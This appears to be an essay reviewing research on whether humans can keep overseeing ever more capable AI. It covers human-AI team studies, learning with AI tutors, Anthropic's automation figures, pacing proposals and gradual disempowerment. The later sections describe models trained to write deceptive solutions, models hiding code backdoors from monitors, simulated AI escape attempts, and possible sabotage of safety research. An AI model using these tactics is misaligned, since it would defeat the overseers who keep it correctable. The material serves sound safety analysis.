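A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents search for new studies and extract the results. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

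| Comparison | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI help improves people's performance, but a person and an AI together still do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In the update, the comparison with the better of the two relies on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself.

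Vaccaro and colleagues also found that using an AI improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, when the AI gave an explanation. Better judgment could account for this, but so could explanations that merely persuaded people to copy a stronger AI. A reanalysis of the 2024 data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), found that combining explanations with feedback on results looked most promising. That fits the experiment with the bad adviser, in which people could judge the model's arguments only after they had seen how its earlier ones turned out.

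### What readable solutions cost

Instead of explaining a finished answer, a model can learn to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to do this on school math problems with a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier:

1. In its helpful role, the prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
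2. In its sneaky role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains on both and gets better at telling them apart.

The small model stands in for a human reader. As training continued, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's honest solutions, which became clearer, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's dishonest ones, which became more convincing.

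Training a model only to get correct answers gave the highest accuracy but the least readable solutions. The game kept the solutions readable, but its accuracy was between those of the original model and the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding it by training one model only to solve problems and a second to rewrite the solutions so that a weaker model can check them, without changing the answers.

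Recent work often leaves out human readers. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) confirms that training for correctness alone makes reasoning harder to follow, but an AI scored the legibility, and the score fell by only 2.1 points. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker model can continue a stronger one's reasoning from partway through. This is a reasonable test of whether one machine can follow another, but the weaker model, like other simulated readers, won't necessarily have trouble in the same places as a person.

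### Learning with the tool, and tests without it

Experiments on learning can separate understanding from ability that depends on AI by testing people without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use ChatGPT. All the students then took a test without it, and another a week later.

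Students with access to ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test and 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher on the second, a week later. Some of the first gain may come from students who broke the rules during the test, which happened more often in the ChatGPT group. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, but the gain there narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is close to the average of 0.19 standard deviations that Contractor and Reyes calculate from 14 other studies.

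These students scored better than the others but rated their knowledge no higher, so they did not overrate what they had learned. Students who had worked without AI exaggerated its benefit, guessing that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points.

Other trials found that AI made learning worse:

- Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high school students GPT-4 to practice math. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that they did 48% better than a control group while practicing, but 17% worse on a later exam without it.
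- Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn something new with or without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test, a large effect of about 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish significantly faster.
- In three experiments by Liu and colleagues, AI improved people's math and reading, but *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that they then performed worse and gave up sooner without it.

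Much of the disagreement seems to come from how people use the tool. Most students in the ChatGPT trial asked it to explain things. A few had it write for them, and their essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but the advantage had disappeared a week later, when they worked without AI. That comparison rests on about six students, who chose how to use the tool. Six experiments reviewed by Contractor and Reyes provide stronger evidence because they randomly steered learners toward using AI as a tutor. Later test scores improved in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One was the trial by Bastani and colleagues, who also tested a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers.

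Reversing the roles, so that the AI evaluates the person's work, may work better still. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes another trial, in which 968 people practiced responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. Most of the skills measured improved by nearly a standard deviation. Prior expertise may matter too. One study found that drafting with AI improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, perhaps because the seniors knew enough to learn from what the AI got right and wrong.

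People's performance with an AI tool is a poor guide to their own skill. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items per minute without it, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, but even then, their scores with the AI would have been a misleading measure of their skill.

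Even the favorable results are small compared with the pace of machine progress. A rise from 50.0% to 53.9% on a test is a relative gain of about 8%. If we crudely assume that this means 8% more understanding, machine progress would offset it in about 12 days under the catch-up formula.

### Do stronger models help people more?

Let *a* be the share of questions the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that a person corrects, and *r* the share of its correct answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. The person's accuracy is then

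*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *r* × *a*

In the safety study, unaided people corrected 36.7% of Sonnet's errors and gave wrong answers to 23.7% of the questions it got right. The formula gives 65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5 = 62.5%, the figure Shi and colleagues report.

A person who reviews every answer improves on the AI only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *r* × *a*. As the AI gets better, this allows fewer and fewer false alarms, even if the person continues to catch half of its errors:

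| AI's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 answers | Correct answers a person can wrongly reject before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.5% |

The calculation gives all errors equal weight, but catching one disastrous plan may justify many false alarms. People also give stronger models harder tasks, so the AI's error rate may not fall as models improve. But errors on harder tasks are probably harder to catch.

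A stronger AI can make the person it helps less accurate. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows this mathematically for people who forget that they and the AI have seen some of the same evidence. For example, if both have read the same misleading report, the person may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation.

The closest thing to a measured trend comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), which randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do ordinary professional tasks with one of 13 models or without AI. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8%. The models' own output improved steadily with the computing power used to train them, but the quality of people's work with them stayed flat. Participants earned nothing extra for a grade above 5 out of 7, which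 may have discouraged some from improving their work. However, the average grade with AI was only 3.9, so most still had a reason to try.

In a smaller comparison, *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) also found a plateau. People answered questions with an AI that looked up documents. They did better with a model of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than with one of 3 billion, but a model of 70 billion brought no further significant improvement. People using the AI outperformed the AI alone at every size, so a plateau doesn't always mean that the person is making the results worse.

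The effect of AI assistance also depends on the person's skill. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of fact-checkers, now more experienced, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate overall.

Experiments with AI judges suggest that a better critic might help people more, as long as they can still check what it points out. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI answered a coding or logic problem, a second criticized the answer, and a weaker one judged it. Criticism helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just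 summarizing them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. But Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier findings that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize, and that several methods of oversight succeed less often as the system being overseen gets stronger.

On this evidence, stronger models have made people faster, but the benefit to their judgment has not grown and may have shrunk. The two meta-analyses don't settle the question, because they cover different tasks and the uncertainty range of the newer estimate (−0.35) includes the older estimate (−0.23).

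No published study seems to have measured the trend directly for human judges. Such a study would give similar people the same kind of difficult answers, some with hidden errors, while the model writing the answers and the model explaining them both improved over several generations. It also seems that no one has tested whether human readers find each new generation's reasoning harder to follow, or whether students taught by newer tutors know more once they no longer have the tutor. The models in these experiments are also old by current standards. Students in the ChatGPT trial used GPT-4o, and the debates shown to human judges were between copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

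## What each answer implies for long-run oversight of AI

The experiments with human judges give little reason to expect that people will get better at supervising AI just because AI improves. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Which methods could last depends on what cognitive tools can do. If the gains from tools compound, supervisors can continue to follow the work they supervise. If tools give only a one-time gain, supervisors have to use the extra time to develop a more durable method. If checking can replace understanding, supervisors can stop following the machine's reasoning, but only where they can state exactly what they want from it.

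### If tools compound

If cognitive tools can keep human understanding in step with machine reasoning, funding them also funds oversight. Under Engelbart's bootstrapping strategy, the people who build ways of inspecting AI would get the tools first.

The catch-up formula implies that if tools doubled what people can understand every year, people would keep up once machine progress slowed to 30% of its present speed. If the gains from tools did not compound, people would eventually fall behind at any steady speed of machine progress. Even weak compounding would therefore make a slowdown much more useful.

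AI development is the clearest current case of tools that speed up toolmaking. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although its estimate of the speedup falls from 2 times to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. The acceleration matters for oversight because Anthropic's own figures suggest that its people understand a shrinking share of the work as it speeds up.

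### What people still review at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* covers the company's work up to mid-2026. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives later figures from Anthropic's stock market filing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a measure of how much research its model Claude leads, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) summarizes the results. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervise.

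| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | over 80% of merged code (May 2026) | over 90% of contributions (September 2026) |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | over 45 times (third quarter of 2026) |
| AI research and development led by Claude | under 1% (February 2026) | about 26% (August 2026) |

The two code figures in each row may count slightly different things, which could explain part of the jump from 8 to 45. Anthropic also says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argues, much as in Amdahl's law, that if coding once took half of an engineer's time and other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that engineers now write code they would once have skipped, such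 as quick trials of ideas, and some of it may need little review.

Reviewers still have far more code to read. If a colleague could review one engineer's daily code in 20 minutes in 2024, 45 times as much code would take 15 hours at the same speed. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before engineers merge them. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which human engineers had missed.

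People see even less of what AI agents do. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that agents made in August. Other software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes the 50 or so with the highest priority to people. Reviewers therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. That may be the best use of their time, but they depend on how well the software ranks the rest.

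The 26% figure also relies on Claude's judgment. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind was. None of the work was fully autonomous. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, but the trend behind it began only this year, so the forecast has a weak basis.

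People still mostly decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended rated the best model's next step above the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

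Good high-level direction doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the details. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is a single remark, but output figures can't measure this loss of understanding.

### If tools give only a one-time gain

Jan Leike, who works on supervising advanced AI, says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate doesn't rise with AI progress. A better interface might raise it once, and a tenfold gain would give supervisors about a year. After that, they would need to rely on checks, on AI overseers they have reason to trust, or on slower AI progress.

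AI overseers are attractive because they can improve along with the systems they oversee. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well this works when the overseer is the weaker of the two. They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to stop a Houdini:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers, the Guards, talk and vote to find the one secret killer among the players.
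- **Debate.** Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers, and the Guard picks one.
- **Backdoor Code.** The Houdini hides a flaw in a program that ordinary tests don't catch, and the Guard inspects the code.
- **Wargames.** In a story that lasts five simulated months, an AI tries to escape from the company that built it while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides whether it escaped.

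Engels and colleagues gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. If these are *G* and *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

They compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it plays perfectly. A simple counting game fit this pattern well. In the oversight games, the outcome depends on whether general ability helps the Guard or the Houdini more. The last column gives the estimated success rate when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability, with intermediate overseers allowed where they help.

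| Game | Guard's skill as models improve | Houdini's skill as models improve | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hardly rises | Rises quickly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays about the same | 9.4% |

The rate for debate looks best, but a judge who picked at random would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

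Backdoor Code is the most worrying game because it is closest to the work that people now hand over to AI. Stronger models won it more often because more of their flawed programs worked as intended, not because they hid the flaws better. The flaws were often obvious to people, so real sabotage by a capable system would probably be harder to catch.

### When a chain of overseers helps

A trusted model could supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise a stronger one still. This makes the gap smaller at each step, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. The chance that the whole chain succeeds depends on how the roles compare at equal ability:

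| Steps in the chain | Guard has a 600-point advantage | Guard has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |

A chain can therefore help a lot when catching a deception is easier than carrying it out. Otherwise, each extra step mainly adds another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues found that longer chains worked best for wide gaps in every game except Backdoor Code, where two steps worked best for mid-sized gaps and one step for larger ones.

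They played only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes failures are independent. That assumption would be wrong if one model passed a flaw on to the next. The Houdinis also misbehaved because they were instructed to, and models that had learned to deceive during training might be more skilled at it.

Long-run oversight has to succeed again with each new generation of AI. If every generation has the same chance *p* of escaping control, and an escape is permanent, the chance that people are still in control falls to one half after

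log(½) / log(1 − *p*)

generations. With the best chain in the table, *p* is about 32%, and this takes less than two generations. If *p* were 1%, it would take 69, or about 34 years with a new generation every six months. None of the four games came anywhere near that level of reliability at a 400-point gap.

### AI assistants for overseers

Developers could give overseers an advantage by training models specifically for oversight. *Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes AI assistants that study other models and report back in terms people can act on. A supervisor might ask an assistant under what conditions a model deliberately underperforms, whether it has a hidden objective, or whether its written reasoning produced its answer.

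The plan uses the fact that many oversight tasks require a lot of searching but little checking. Finding a question that makes a chatbot encourage self-harm may take millions of attempts, but the harmful answer is easy to recognize. Similarly, researchers can test a description of what activates one part of a neural network by using it to predict that part's activity on new text. Because software can score these tasks, developers can train assistants on enormous numbers of them and improve oversight by adding computing power. A small model trained to write such descriptions has already outperformed GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model.

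In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) hopes that specialized agents trained on vast amounts of safety data will keep pace with AI capabilities. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes a single training objective for oversight models, meant to be as general as next-word prediction has been for language models.

More computing power would improve the assistants but not the supervisor's reading speed. A supervisor with time for a 20-page report gets 20 pages whether the assistant has studied a thousand transcripts or a billion, so the assistant has to leave out more as the number of transcripts grows.

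The supervisor also needs a reason to trust the assistant, and a second assistant that checks the first would need to be trusted too. The assistant can support some reports with evidence, such as the conversation in which a model gave dangerous advice, but it has no comparable evidence when it reports finding no hidden objective. Researchers could plant objectives in test models and count how many the assistant finds, but real ones might be better hidden.

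A model may also learn to fool the assistant if its training rewards passing the assistant's inspection. Using the assistant only for audits gives the model less opportunity to learn this, but audits don't directly correct the problems they reveal.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems that do research could sabotage safety experiments or tamper with the training of future models. AI systems already do some safety research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

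This is encouraging for the plan to turn computing power into oversight. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Problems that nobody can score automatically would be harder to hand over to AI.

### Limiting the pace

If neither people nor their assistants can keep up, laboratories could slow AI down. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a particular milestone.

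If cognitive tools give human understanding only a one-time gain, making AI progress wait for milestones in human readiness fits better than holding it to a fixed lower speed, which would only delay the point at which people fall behind. But if the ceiling on understanding really is fixed, people might never be ready, and laboratories would have a growing incentive to make the milestones easier.

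Limits also require good measurements. Pachocki suggests pretraining loss as one measure, which tracks how well a model compresses text before developers train it further to solve problems and write code. That later training can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss, so the measure could miss important progress. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Access to internal data doesn't remove the difficulty, since METR says much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

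People may also notice only afterwards that a system has crossed a limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 15 models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review nearly four months later, long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. A threshold would have to leave at least that much margin to be useful.

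Coordination may be harder still. Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It adds that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company considers computing power one of the easiest inputs to verify, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock market filing that it won't slow down alone. In his reading, its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic therefore has strong reasons to keep going, even though it has publicly argued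 for a slowdown.

### If checking is enough

If checking can replace understanding, people can keep control of anything they can specify, however fast machines advance. Suppose a city lets AI run its water supply. Independent instruments confirm that the pressure never drops too low, the water is clean and the costs stay within budget. These checks work just as well if the control system becomes a thousand times more complicated. But nobody thought to require that repair crews still be able to find the valves and close them by hand. Ten years later, the system has passed every check, but the city can't run its water supply without it.

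*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) quotes a similar warning from AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2019 that machine learning would make people better at getting "what we can measure" and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. The city could add a rule about valves once someone noticed the problem, but as the system got harder to follow, fewer people would understand it well enough to notice the next problem.

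### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues apply this concern to whole societies. They argue that people can lose influence even if no AI plots against them and no single decision is disastrous. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to listen when enough of them object, and a company has to keep its workers. As AI takes over the work, institutions have less reason to pay attention to people's wishes.

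Competition makes it costly to keep people involved. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are faster too. A firm whose managers take a day to read each contract would lose business to one that signs in a second.

A lack of understanding then makes the change hard to undo. Voters and shareholders may keep all their formal powers, but they can't use them well without knowing what to ask for and what would break. The city could legally take back its water supply at any time, but it would no longer have anyone who knew how to operate it.

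*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that this argument and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. AI development needs chip factories, electricity, investors and working courts, so it might stall if the institutions that provide them deteriorated. People who lost their jobs might also vote to restrict AI while their votes still counted.

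This reply is stronger against Kasirzadeh, who expects AI to weaken political and economic systems, possibly until they collapse. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that institutions might keep working well for AI development while working badly for people. Some governments with large oil revenues, for example, have kept the wells running while neglecting citizens whose taxes they didn't need.

Another possible reply is that people could rely on loyal AI advisers to look after their interests, as they now rely on lawyers without reading every law. This seems more promising, but people can rely on lawyers partly because clients can compare them and others understand the law well enough to discipline bad ones. Before people could rely on AI advisers in the same way, someone would have to work out how to oversee them. The advisers' clients would also need something to bargain with, such as labor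 that companies still wanted or votes that governments still had to win.
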